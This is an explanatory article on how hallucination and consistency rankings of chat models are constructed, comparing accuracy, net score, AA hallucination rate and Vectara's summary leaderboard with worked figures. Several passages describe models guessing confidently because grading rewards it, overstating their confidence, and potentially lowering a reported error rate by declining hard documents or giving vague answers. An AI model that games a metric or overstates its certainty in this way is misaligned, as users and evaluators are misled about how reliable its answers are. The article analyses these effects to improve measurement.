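# Comparing chat models on hallucination and answer consistency: how the rankings are made and what they can show

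## What hallucination and consistency comparisons measure

Chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to hold a conversation. They sometimes state false things in the same tone as true ones, which is called hallucination. Companies and researchers publish rankings of models by how often they hallucinate. Some also compare models on consistency, meaning how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. A ranking usually gives each model one percentage, which depends on what the tester asked, what they counted as an error, and how they scored the replies.

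### False statements and unsupported ones

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as sound but that is false or unsupported by the source the user told it to work from. Hallucinations include factuality errors, which are false statements about the world, and faithfulness errors, which are statements that the supplied document does not support, whether or not they are true. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) classifies hallucinations by this distinction.

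A hallucinated detail can be true. Maynez and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a document about a London mayoral election that never mentions the year. A model's summary added "2016", which was correct and also appeared in the human-written summary, but nobody could have got it from the document. A checker would mark it as an error when comparing the summary with the document, but not when checking it against the facts. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the unsupported content in machine-written summaries was true, and thought some of it useful as background. Its usefulness depends on the reader's purpose, since the year helps a newspaper reader, but a lawyer who wants to know what a contract says does not want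 true facts from elsewhere mixed in.

Avoiding one kind of error can also mean making the other. Suppose a document wrongly states that Cape Town hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics, and a user asks where the document says the games took place. The answer "Cape Town" would be faithful to the document but false, and changing it to "Paris" would make it true but unfaithful.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the user's input or with the model's training text, so a factual mistake is not in itself a hallucination. It gives the example of a model whose training text ends in September 2023 and that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By this definition, the model is out of date but has not hallucinated. The paper separates the two problems because teaching a model to abstain reduces invention but adds no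 knowledge, so they need different fixes and different tests. The definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training text, and *HalluLens* has to assume that it includes Wikipedia.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) instead mark answers against authoritative sources in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual recall from the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis. Their test would count Tokyo as wrong. Researchers still disagree about the definition. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reviews the rival definitions and, like Bang and colleagues, separates factuality from hallucination. Two tables headed "hallucination rate" can therefore count different things.

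### Accuracy, consistency and calibration

An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer or says it does not know. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, including those it abstains on. A model that gets 40 out of 100 questions right and declines the other 60 therefore has the same 40% accuracy as a model that gets the other 60 wrong, though most people would much rather use the model that declines.

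Consistency is the degree to which a model's answers agree when someone repeats or rewords the same question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The disagreement alone shows that at least two of the answers were wrong. In fact all three were, because the birthday is in autumn. Agreement reveals much less about accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

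Current models are sometimes consistently wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention each of 30 statements. They put each statement to each model twelve times, three times in each of four request formats. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra gave the same label all twelve times on 28 statements, but six of those labels were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same label every time on only 25 statements, but just one of those labels was wrong, and 87% of all its replies were right, compared with 76% of Astra's. Astra therefore ranks above Sonnet on consistency but below it on accuracy. Thirty statements are too few to settle which model is better at contracts, but they are enough to show that the two rankings can differ.

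Small models can often repeat the same wrong answer. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) asked Google's small Gemma 2 model 200 medical licensing questions, each worded five ways. On 77 of the questions, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times. Using a larger model does not clearly solve this problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied two older families of open models and found that errors that varied between attempts became much rarer as the models grew, while repeated errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly.

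Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to a set of answers, about 80% of them are correct. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) found a far wider gap in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open problems in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 problems that survived an audit, its average stated chance of success was 62%, and it solved nine, or 10%. Research mathematics differs greatly from recalling facts, so the size of that gap should not carry over. The model's higher estimates did tend to fall on the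 problems it went on to solve, so they were useful for ranking the problems even though they were far too high as probabilities.

Calibration is separate from accuracy. Across 15 models and 200 questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Calibration is also separate from hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has no calibration error.

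### From a question to a rank

In any comparison of this sort, usually called a benchmark, the tester chooses questions, fixes the instructions and model settings, collects and grades the answers, applies a formula and ranks the models. An invented question can go through all of these steps.

Suppose the tester finds, in a printed history of a lighthouse service, that the lighthouse at Port Ellery changed from oil to electric light in 1931. A first draft of the question might be "When did the Port Ellery lighthouse get a new lamp?" A lighthouse gets many new lamps, so the tester changes the question to "In what year did the lighthouse at Port Ellery change from oil to electric light?", which has one short answer to check against. Artificial Analysis uses an automated system to write and revise the 6,000 questions of AA-Omniscience. The system turned a draft that asked which case "addressed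 remoteness of damage in contract law" into a question about a Privy Council case from 2020, and it threw out drafts it could not repair. It also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough.

The tester next chooses the instructions and settings. The lighthouse question tests how well a model searches if web search is on, and what it retained from training if search is off. The tester may also set the reasoning effort, which is how much a model works through a problem before answering, and decides whether to mention abstention, or declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues switched tools off and told each model to answer only if confident, because declining was better than a wrong answer. Suppose the lighthouse tester does the same.

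The tester then collects replies from four models. One reply per model may be enough for a hallucination test. For a consistency test, the tester would ask each model the question several times, or in several wordings, and compare its replies with one another.

A person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model then grades the replies. AA-Omniscience uses a language model and four labels: correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstention. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, a reply of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain without checking a source is an abstention. With those labels, the lighthouse replies score as follows on two common measures, accuracy and the net score. The net score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly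 minus the percentage it answers incorrectly, with abstentions counting as zero.

| Model | Reply | Label | Points for accuracy | Points for net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "1931" | correct | 1 | +1 |
| B | "the early 1930s" | partially correct | 0 | 0 |
| C | "1934" | incorrect | 0 | −1 |
| D | "I don't know" | abstention | 0 | 0 |

The last step is to add up each model's points over hundreds or thousands of questions and rank the models by total. On this question, model A comes first under both formulas. The other three models tie on accuracy, but model C, which made up a year, comes last on the net score.

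A faithfulness test follows the same steps but uses a document instead of a bare question. The tester gives each model a page about the lighthouse and asks for a summary, and the grader checks the summary against the page. If the page leaves out the year and a model supplies "1931", the grader should mark an error, even though the same answer earned full points in the test above.

### Why models guess

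Kalai and colleagues (2025) trace confident falsehoods to the two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the statistical patterns in a huge body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur millions of times, but a private person's birthday follows none and may appear in the text once or never.

They make this precise by linking the writing of statements to the sorting of them. Imagine a test that mixes true statements and random plausible falsehoods, half and half, where the task is to say which is which. Any language model can take it: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

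error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible false ones, and δ a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to make small. The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mix. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so the |V|/|E| term hardly matters, and a model that cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones must often write a wrong one. For arbitrary facts of this kind, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If that share is 20% for birthdays, one expects the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once serve here as a gauge of how many never appear at all. Capitals of countries appear over and over, and models rarely miss them.

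All this holds even if the training text contains no errors. But it concerns the model before further training. It does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, because a model can decline to answer.

Later training fails to teach models to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues blame the grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning the point and an abstention has none, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. Developers choose among models by such scores, so they favor models that guess.

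OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

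The 2026 paper adds evidence that such grading is the norm and that it hinders fixes. Of ten widely used evaluations that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. They also tried a simple fix on four models from different developers: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Wrong answers and accuracy both fell for all four models, with GPT-5's accuracy dropping from 49% to 42%. A developer who went by accuracy alone would reject the fix. The argument that grading rewards guessing is solid, but neither paper compares the same model trained under two grading schemes, so the share of today's hallucinations that this incentive explains is unknown.

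### Who publishes the comparisons

Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis rank models from many developers. They need model buyers to trust the numbers, and they need a test that produces clearly different scores for different models. Jackson and colleagues aimed, among other things, to make AA-Omniscience difficult for the best current models, so its error rates are little help in estimating how often a model makes mistakes on everyday questions.

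Academics need results new enough to publish, and they often work with whatever models they can afford. Hariprasad, for example, ran five small models on an ordinary computer processor. Academia and industry also overlap. Bang and Ji led the work on HalluLens as interns at Meta, which builds its own language models.

Some vendors that sell tools to detect or reduce hallucinations also publish rankings. One is Vectara, which runs a well-known leaderboard for errors in summaries. These vendors know the problem well, and they gain customers when buyers worry about hallucination and accept their way of measuring it.

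Model developers report results for their own models and choose which figure to headline. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy is often the headline figure for SimpleQA, although the test's creators did not intend this, and cite Google's launch of Gemini 3 as an example. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, and their leading example favors OpenAI's newer model, which abstains far more than its predecessor. The arithmetic of guessing is the same whoever presents it, but a company whose models have learned to abstain stands to gain if leaderboards start to reward abstention.

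## How wrong, correct and declined answers become a score

Once the grader has labeled every reply, each model has four counts: *c* correct answers, *p* partially correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *a* abstentions. They add up to the number of questions. The usual measures are all fractions built from these counts, and they differ mainly in which replies the denominator includes.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
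|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | right answers as a share of all questions |
| Wrong-answer rate | i / (c + p + i + a) | wrong answers as a share of all questions |
| Error rate when answering | i / (c + p + i) | wrong answers as a share of the questions the model tried |
| AA hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | wrong answers as a share of replies that were not fully correct |
| Net score | 100 (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | percentage right minus percentage wrong |

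The AA hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis publishes as "hallucination rate", is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong and declined answers combined. Leaving out correct answers can produce odd results. A model that gets 99 questions out of 100 right and the last one wrong has a rate of 100%, while a model that declines all 100 has a rate of 0%.

The wrong-answer rate is accuracy minus the net score. The AA hallucination rate is the wrong-answer rate divided by the share of questions the model did not get fully right. A reader who has two of these four figures can therefore usually work out the other two. The error rate when answering also depends on how many replies were partial answers.

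OpenAI's SimpleQA, which Jason Wei and colleagues released in 2024, has no label for partial answers. Besides accuracy, it reports "correct given attempted", which is c/(c + i), and an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of that and accuracy. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model cannot get a high F-score by answering a few easy questions and declining the rest. Of the two OpenAI models compared earlier, o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) scores 24% on both correct given attempted and the F-score. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong) scores higher on both, at 46% and 30%.

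The F-score still rewards a lot of guessing. It is twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of the total number of questions and the number attempted, so one more guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. This threshold is lower for weaker models. For o4-mini, any guess with better than a 12% chance of being right would help.

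Wei and colleagues also suggested a score that adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer and counts abstentions as zero. Jackson and colleagues adopted the idea for AA-Omniscience and set the penalty at one point, which gives the net score.

### AA-Omniscience and its first results

A penalty for wrong answers is fair only if the models are told they may decline. Jackson and colleagues put an instruction before every question that says this, names the topic, and asks for the answer without explanation.

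The prompt ranks admitting ignorance above giving a wrong answer, but doesn't specify how much better it is. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, but the prompt doesn't include that threshold. A model can follow the instruction whether it answers only when it is 90% sure or also when it is 55% sure. Some of the difference between models on this test therefore comes from how cautiously each one interprets the same vague instruction.

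If a reply states that the model does not know and then gives two possible answers, the grader should count it as an abstention, even if one of the answers is right. An empty reply is also an abstention.

The first results came out in November 2025 and covered 36 models. Artificial Analysis (2025) named Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus the winner on the net score and xAI's Grok 4 the winner on accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of the questions right and had a net score of 4.8, so it got about 31% wrong. Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (at high reasoning effort) both got 39% right. Their AA hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, which work out at about 39% and 49% of all questions wrong. This puts Grok 4's net score close to zero and GPT-5's near −10.

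Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, got only 16% of the questions right. But its AA hallucination rate was 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions, for a net score near −6. That was higher than GPT-5's net score, even though Haiku gave less than half as many correct answers.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. A model that abstained from every question would have scored zero and, as Jackson and colleagues point out, placed fourth. The most reluctant model still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most reluctant attempted 65%. Even so, it is awkward for a test of knowledge that 33 of the 36 models would have done no worse by declining everything.

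Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that always abstained would stay at 0. GPT-5 would score about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5, whereas Claude 4.5 Haiku ranks higher under the full deduction.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly and had an AA hallucination rate of 88%, which means it gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of the whole test. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported both figures but described the hallucination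 rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. That description cannot be right, because correct and incorrect answers would then add up to 142% of the total.

### Four models on the December 2026 board

Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to a revised question set, version 1.1, in October, and on average models score about two points lower on it. The new set has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once.

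In early December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest AA hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B had the next lowest, at 8%. It is tiny by current standards, with 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

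Fable 5.2's AA hallucination rate can be calculated from its other two figures. Subtracting 67 from 79 shows that it answered 12% of all questions wrong. The questions it did not get fully right make up 21% of the total, and 12 out of 21 is about 57%. Because the figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts Carbon's accuracy at high effort at 58%, ten points above Argon's, so Argon got about 48% right. Its net score was 46, so it got about 2% wrong. Its AA hallucination rate gives the same result, since 4% of the remaining 52% is also about 2%.

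The same article has enough figures to add two more models. Carbon at high effort had a net score of 54 and an AA hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort had a net score of 48 and a rate of 50%, so it must have got about 65% right. The table applies the five formulas to all four models and to an imaginary model that always abstains. The error rates when answering assume that partial answers were rare, and would be somewhat lower if they were common.

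| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-answer rate | Error rate when answering | AA hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 21% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4.5% | 7% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 46 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0 |

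The five formulas rank the four real models in four different orders, even though all five use the same graded answers. Argon comes last on accuracy and the net score, and first on the other three measures.

Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable got about 14 more right than Claude Opus and about five fewer wrong, yet its AA hallucination rate is higher, 57% against 50%. The rate's denominator leaves out correct answers, so it is 21 questions for Fable and 35 for Opus, and wrong answers make up a larger share of Fable's. Anyone who reads "hallucination rate" as "how often the model makes things up" would wrongly conclude that Fable does so more often than Opus.

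For the same reason, a model's AA hallucination rate can rise when it gets more questions right. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 28. Its rate is 12 out of the 40 it didn't get right, or 30%. If it then gets 19 of the declined questions right, its rate rises to 57% with no new wrong answers. This effect explains only a little of the gap between Argon's 4% and Carbon's 11%. If Carbon had kept its own accuracy but given only as many wrong answers as Argon, its rate would have been about 5%. The rest of the gap comes from Carbon answering wrongly about twice as often.

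### Low rates from models that decline nearly everything

In September 2026, when the old questions were still in use, a different model led each of the three measures on the board that Jackson and colleagues set up. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. MiniCPM5-1B, a model of about one billion parameters, had the lowest AA hallucination rate, 1%, and the next lowest was 12%.

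A rate of 1% means that MiniCPM5-1B gave wrong answers to at most about 1% of all questions, and it almost certainly declined nearly all the rest. It is very unlikely to have answered them correctly, because the best model of the time missed a third of the questions, and Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rises with model size among open models.

A model can get a low AA hallucination rate by declining almost every question. Suppose it declines 5,900 of 6,000 questions and answers the other 100, getting 40 right and 60 wrong. Its AA hallucination rate is 60 out of the 5,960 questions it didn't get right, or 1%. Its accuracy is 0.7%, and 60% of the answers it gives are wrong.

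A score of exactly 0% needs even more care, because empty replies count as abstentions and a technical fault could therefore produce one. On a board from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the reasoning version of Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%, although the first published results for Claude 4.1 Opus imply a rate of about 49%. That version may have declined every question it could not answer, or a fault may have produced empty replies. It is impossible to tell which from the percentage alone.

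News coverage often misreports these rates as shares of all questions. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time, and that the best of 25 models in another comparison, xAI's Grok 4.2, hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. Both figures are AA hallucination rates. Voss also reported that Carbon got at least 45% of the questions right. The 4.2% applies only to the remaining questions, at most 55% of the test, so Carbon was wrong on no more than about 2.3% of all questions. The misreading makes Carbon look worse than it was. Readers would more likely overrate MiniCPM5-1B, which hardly ever answers, by assuming that it rarely fails.

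### How much a wrong answer should cost

The net score avoids this problem by counting right and wrong answers together, but it has to fix an exchange rate between them. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and an abstention scores zero. A model with a probability q of being right can expect

q − k(1 − q)

points from answering. This is more than zero only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). With no penalty, every guess is worth making. A penalty of half a point makes answering pay above a one-third chance of being right, one point above 50%, and nine points above 90%.

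A model's score is its accuracy minus k times its wrong-answer rate, both in percent, where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. Rescoring the models' existing answers with different values of k shows how much their ranking depends on the penalty.

| Penalty k | Answering pays above | Fable 5.2 (max) | Carbon (high) | Argon (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 58 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 73 | 56 | 47 |
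| 1 | 50% | 67 | 54 | 46 |
| 3.1 | 76% | 42 | 44 | 42 |
| 4 | 80% | 31 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 91% | −41 | 13 | 28 |

Fable and Argon have equal scores when the penalty k is 3.1, where 79 − 12k equals 48 − 2k. Because the published figures are rounded, the true crossover could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 3.7. On this evidence, Fable is the better choice of the two if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, and Argon is better if it does clearly more. Carbon at high effort scores slightly higher than both for penalties between about 2.8 and 4, but the three scores are so close in that range that rounding could decide their order.

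The swap point in the table, about 76%, is also the share of Fable's additional answers that are right. Per 100 questions, Fable gives 31 more right answers than Argon and 10 more wrong ones. Choosing between the two models depends on whether extra answers with that accuracy are worth having.

A heavy penalty is a little unfair to Fable, though, because the prompt did not say how large the penalty was. If it had said that a wrong answer would lose ten points, Fable might have declined many of the questions it got wrong, along with some that it got right. The table therefore compares the models' answers under one vague instruction, and it can't be used to predict how they would do if the prompt stated the penalty.

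Two models can also reach nearly the same net score in different ways. On the old questions, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a net score of 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43. Argon had 50% right and about 7.5% wrong, while Astra had 63% right and about 19% wrong. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to a little over 1.1 would have put Argon ahead. A buyer who saw only the net scores would not know that Astra gave about two and a half times as many wrong answers as Argon.

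Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately instead of using the net score. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience 10% of the index and 100% minus the AA hallucination rate another 5%. Out of those 15 points, Fable gets about 10.0, Carbon at high effort about 10.3 and Argon 9.6. Fable's 13-point lead over Carbon on the net score therefore becomes a near tie. A model that always abstained would get 5 of the 15 points for its hallucination rate of zero. That seems hard to defend in a measure of intelligence, although the other evaluations in the index would still give such a model a low overall score.

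### Which measure suits which user

Accuracy is a good score for people who can easily check an answer. A programmer who asks for the name of a function will find out within seconds whether it exists, so a wrong answer is only slightly worse than no answer, and the model that is right most often is the most useful. The same is true for a researcher who wants leads to follow up in a library.

Someone who has an answer and cannot easily check it needs to know the model's error rate when answering. This is about 13% for Fable and about 4% for Argon, at least on questions as hard as these. A model could get an error rate of zero by answering one easy question and declining the rest, so the error rate must be reported with coverage, the share of questions for which the model gives a real answer. Argon's coverage was about 50% and Fable's was at least 91%.

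An organization that uses a model to answer a steady stream of questions will care about how many false statements it sends out, which it can estimate directly from the wrong-answer rate. On 10,000 questions like these, Fable would give about 1,200 wrong answers and 7,900 right ones, while Argon would give about 200 wrong and 4,800 right. Argon may be the better choice if a human expert answers the roughly 5,000 questions it declines, but otherwise about half of the customers get no answer.

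There is also a good case for the AA hallucination rate, despite its odd behavior. The wrong-answer rate depends both on how many questions a model can answer correctly and on how often it guesses at the rest. A model that can answer nearly every question will have few wrong answers even if it never declines. Artificial Analysis tries to isolate the guessing, which matters most when people ask about things beyond what a model was trained on. Suppose a company asks Fable and Argon about internal projects that were in neither model's training data. Accuracy would be close to zero for both, so the wrong-answer rate and the AA hallucination rate would be nearly the same. If the models behaved as they did on the test, Fable would invent an answer more than half the time and Argon about one time in 25.

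That assumption is doubtful because the two rates describe behavior on different questions. The questions Fable failed on are the hardest fifth of the test for it, while those Argon failed on include many that Fable could answer. A model may also detect gaps in its knowledge more easily when a question is about an unfamiliar project than when it is about an obscure detail of a familiar subject. A fairer comparison would measure how often each model declined, using only the questions that neither answered correctly.

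A low AA hallucination rate is also useful when the model can look things up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little factual knowledge may suit systems with search tools if they decline questions they can't answer, because a declined answer can trigger a search, unlike a confident wrong one. By that reasoning, even a tiny model with a very low rate could be useful if it answers the easy questions and declines the rest.

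The net score suits people for whom a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right answer does good. Others can set their own penalty, k, and recalculate the score from accuracy and the wrong-answer rate. For example, a pharmacist might decide that one wrong dose cancels out twenty right ones. With k = 20, Fable scores −161, Carbon at high effort scores −32, and Argon scores 8. Of the three, only Argon does better than not asking at all, which scores 0.

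## How the choice of questions and documents changes the order

The scores in the previous section all come from short questions that models answered from memory. The order of the models can change a great deal in tests that use other material. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models on four kinds of task. OpenAI's o3 came fourth at recalling facts and fourteenth at answering from a supplied document.

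Most hallucination tests use one or more of five kinds of material.

| Test material | What it can detect | What it misses | Use it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short recall questions | wrong facts, guessing | mistakes in longer explanations | asking for a name, date or number with search off |
| Summary of a supplied document | details the document does not support | mistakes in the document itself, important points left out | summarizing reports, answering from search results |
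| Long answers split into claims | wrong details in mostly sound text, bad citations | claims too vague to check | background research in law, medicine or science |
| Questions about things that do not exist | invention where the right reply is "there is no such thing" | how much the model knows about real things | a user who misremembers a product, paper or court case |
| Multi-turn conversations | mistakes carried over from one reply to the next | little of its own, but costs more to run and grade | a long working session with a chat model |

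Error rates are also usually per document in summary tests and per claim in tests of long answers, while in recall tests they are per question. If a model gets 5% of its claims wrong and the errors occur at random, an answer with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. A rate of 5% per claim is therefore much worse than a rate of 5% per answer.

### Vectara's short news stories

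Vectara's leaderboard measures faithfulness errors in summaries. The company asks every model to summarize the same documents, then checks the summaries with its own detection model, HHEM. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM marks as hallucinated.

In August 2025, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* still used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail. Vectara prompted each model to stick to the passage and summarize its core information concisely. Because of content restrictions, 169 of the documents were rejected by at least one model, so Vectara calculated every model's hallucination rate on the other 831.

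By then the documents were so easy that the test could not separate good models from one another. Nearly 100 of the roughly 160 entries had hallucination rates below 5%. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, had a rate of 3.7%, slightly better than the 4.2% of Claude Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's flagship. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by that time very old, had a rate of 1.9%. Vectara's own model, Mockingbird 2 Echo, ranked fifth with 0.9%.

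A small difference in the number of bad summaries could move a model many places in the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort wrote about 12 bad summaries out of 831 (1.4%), and Google's cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote about 24 (2.9%). About 30 other entries ranked between them.

### Longer and harder documents

In November 2025 Vectara replaced the whole set of documents because so many models had similar scores near the top. The new set has 7,731 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Vectara classes 3,792 of them as low complexity and 3,939 as high complexity. Its example of a low-complexity text is a magazine-style piece about panic attacks, and its high-complexity example is a page from a chip manual about which pins set the boot mode. The subjects include law, medicine, finance, sports and technology.

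The prompt also changed, and now requires the model to use only the passage, infer nothing, keep the tone, and write no more than 20% of the original length. If the text is unreadable, irrelevant or too thin to summarize, the model should use a fixed sentence to say that it can't summarize it.

| Model | Old documents, August 2025 | New documents, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high effort), 4.9% (minimal effort) | above 10% |
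| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI's open model) | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not yet released | 13.6% |

Flash-Lite went from behind more than 40 other entries to first place, although its hallucination rate hardly changed. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b had both ranked ahead of it, but their rates at least doubled. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its strongest model, did not make the top 25.

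The documents probably explain much of the change. Vectara found that rates were consistently higher on the high-complexity articles and tended to rise with length. But the prompt changed at the same time, and the detector may have changed too. The August table used version 2.1 of HHEM, while DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's description of the project from May 2026, gives version 2.3. Most of the models that did badly are also reasoning models. To find out how much each change contributed, someone would have to run the same models on the old documents with the new prompt and detector.

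Length matters partly because HHEM gives each summary a single verdict. According to DEV.co, the articles run from 50 to 24,000 words, so the 20% rule allows ten words for the shortest and 4,800 for the longest. A 4,800-word summary is far more likely to contain an unsupported detail than the summaries of August 2025, most of which averaged 60 to 120 words. Since 20% is an upper limit, a model that writes well below it also has fewer chances to include one. Vectara publishes the average summary length for this reason but does not adjust the hallucination rate for it.

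### Summaries that a model declines to write

Vectara reports coverage, which it calls the answer rate, next to the hallucination rate. On the old documents, Moonshot's Kimi K2 ranked sixth with a hallucination rate of 1.1%, but it summarized only 89.5% of the 1,000 documents. Refusing documents could not make its hallucination rate look better than other models' rates, because Vectara excluded any document that a model refused from the calculation for all models.

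The new leaderboard calculates each model's error rate on whichever articles that model summarized, so a model can lower its rate by declining the hard ones. Suppose a model makes errors in 4% of its summaries of simple articles and 12% of its summaries of complex ones. If it summarizes everything, its rate is 8.1%. If it declines enough complex articles that it summarizes only 63% of the total, its rate falls to 5.8%, even though its summaries are no more accurate.

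Vectara's November chart of the top 25 left out models with coverage below 95%. With that cutoff, the model in the example could lower its rate only from 8.1% to 7.9%. A table without a cutoff needs more careful reading. If two models have very different coverage, the ideal comparison uses their rates on the articles that both summarized.

A model can also reduce its risk of error by answering vaguely instead of declining. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and gets the reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." This reply is faithful to the source report but useless to the user. Cheng and colleagues' document test counts such replies as failures, whereas Vectara's hallucination rate would not count them as hallucinations.

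Vectara's test suits a company that wants summaries of contracts, manuals or news. Vectara also offers it as a guide to systems that search a collection of documents and answer from what they find. It fits those systems less well because their users ask narrow questions, and the search may return documents that contradict one another or don't contain the answer.

### Long answers with sources, over several turns

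A researcher who asks a chat model about a field gets several paragraphs of claims, often with citations, and then asks follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in this kind of conversation. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model, acting as the user, writes a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so each conversation has three turns.

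Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite sources. The grading system splits the replies into single claims, looks up each cited source, reads its full text where possible, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as hallucinated. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA contains "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but it says that the answers should not change over time.

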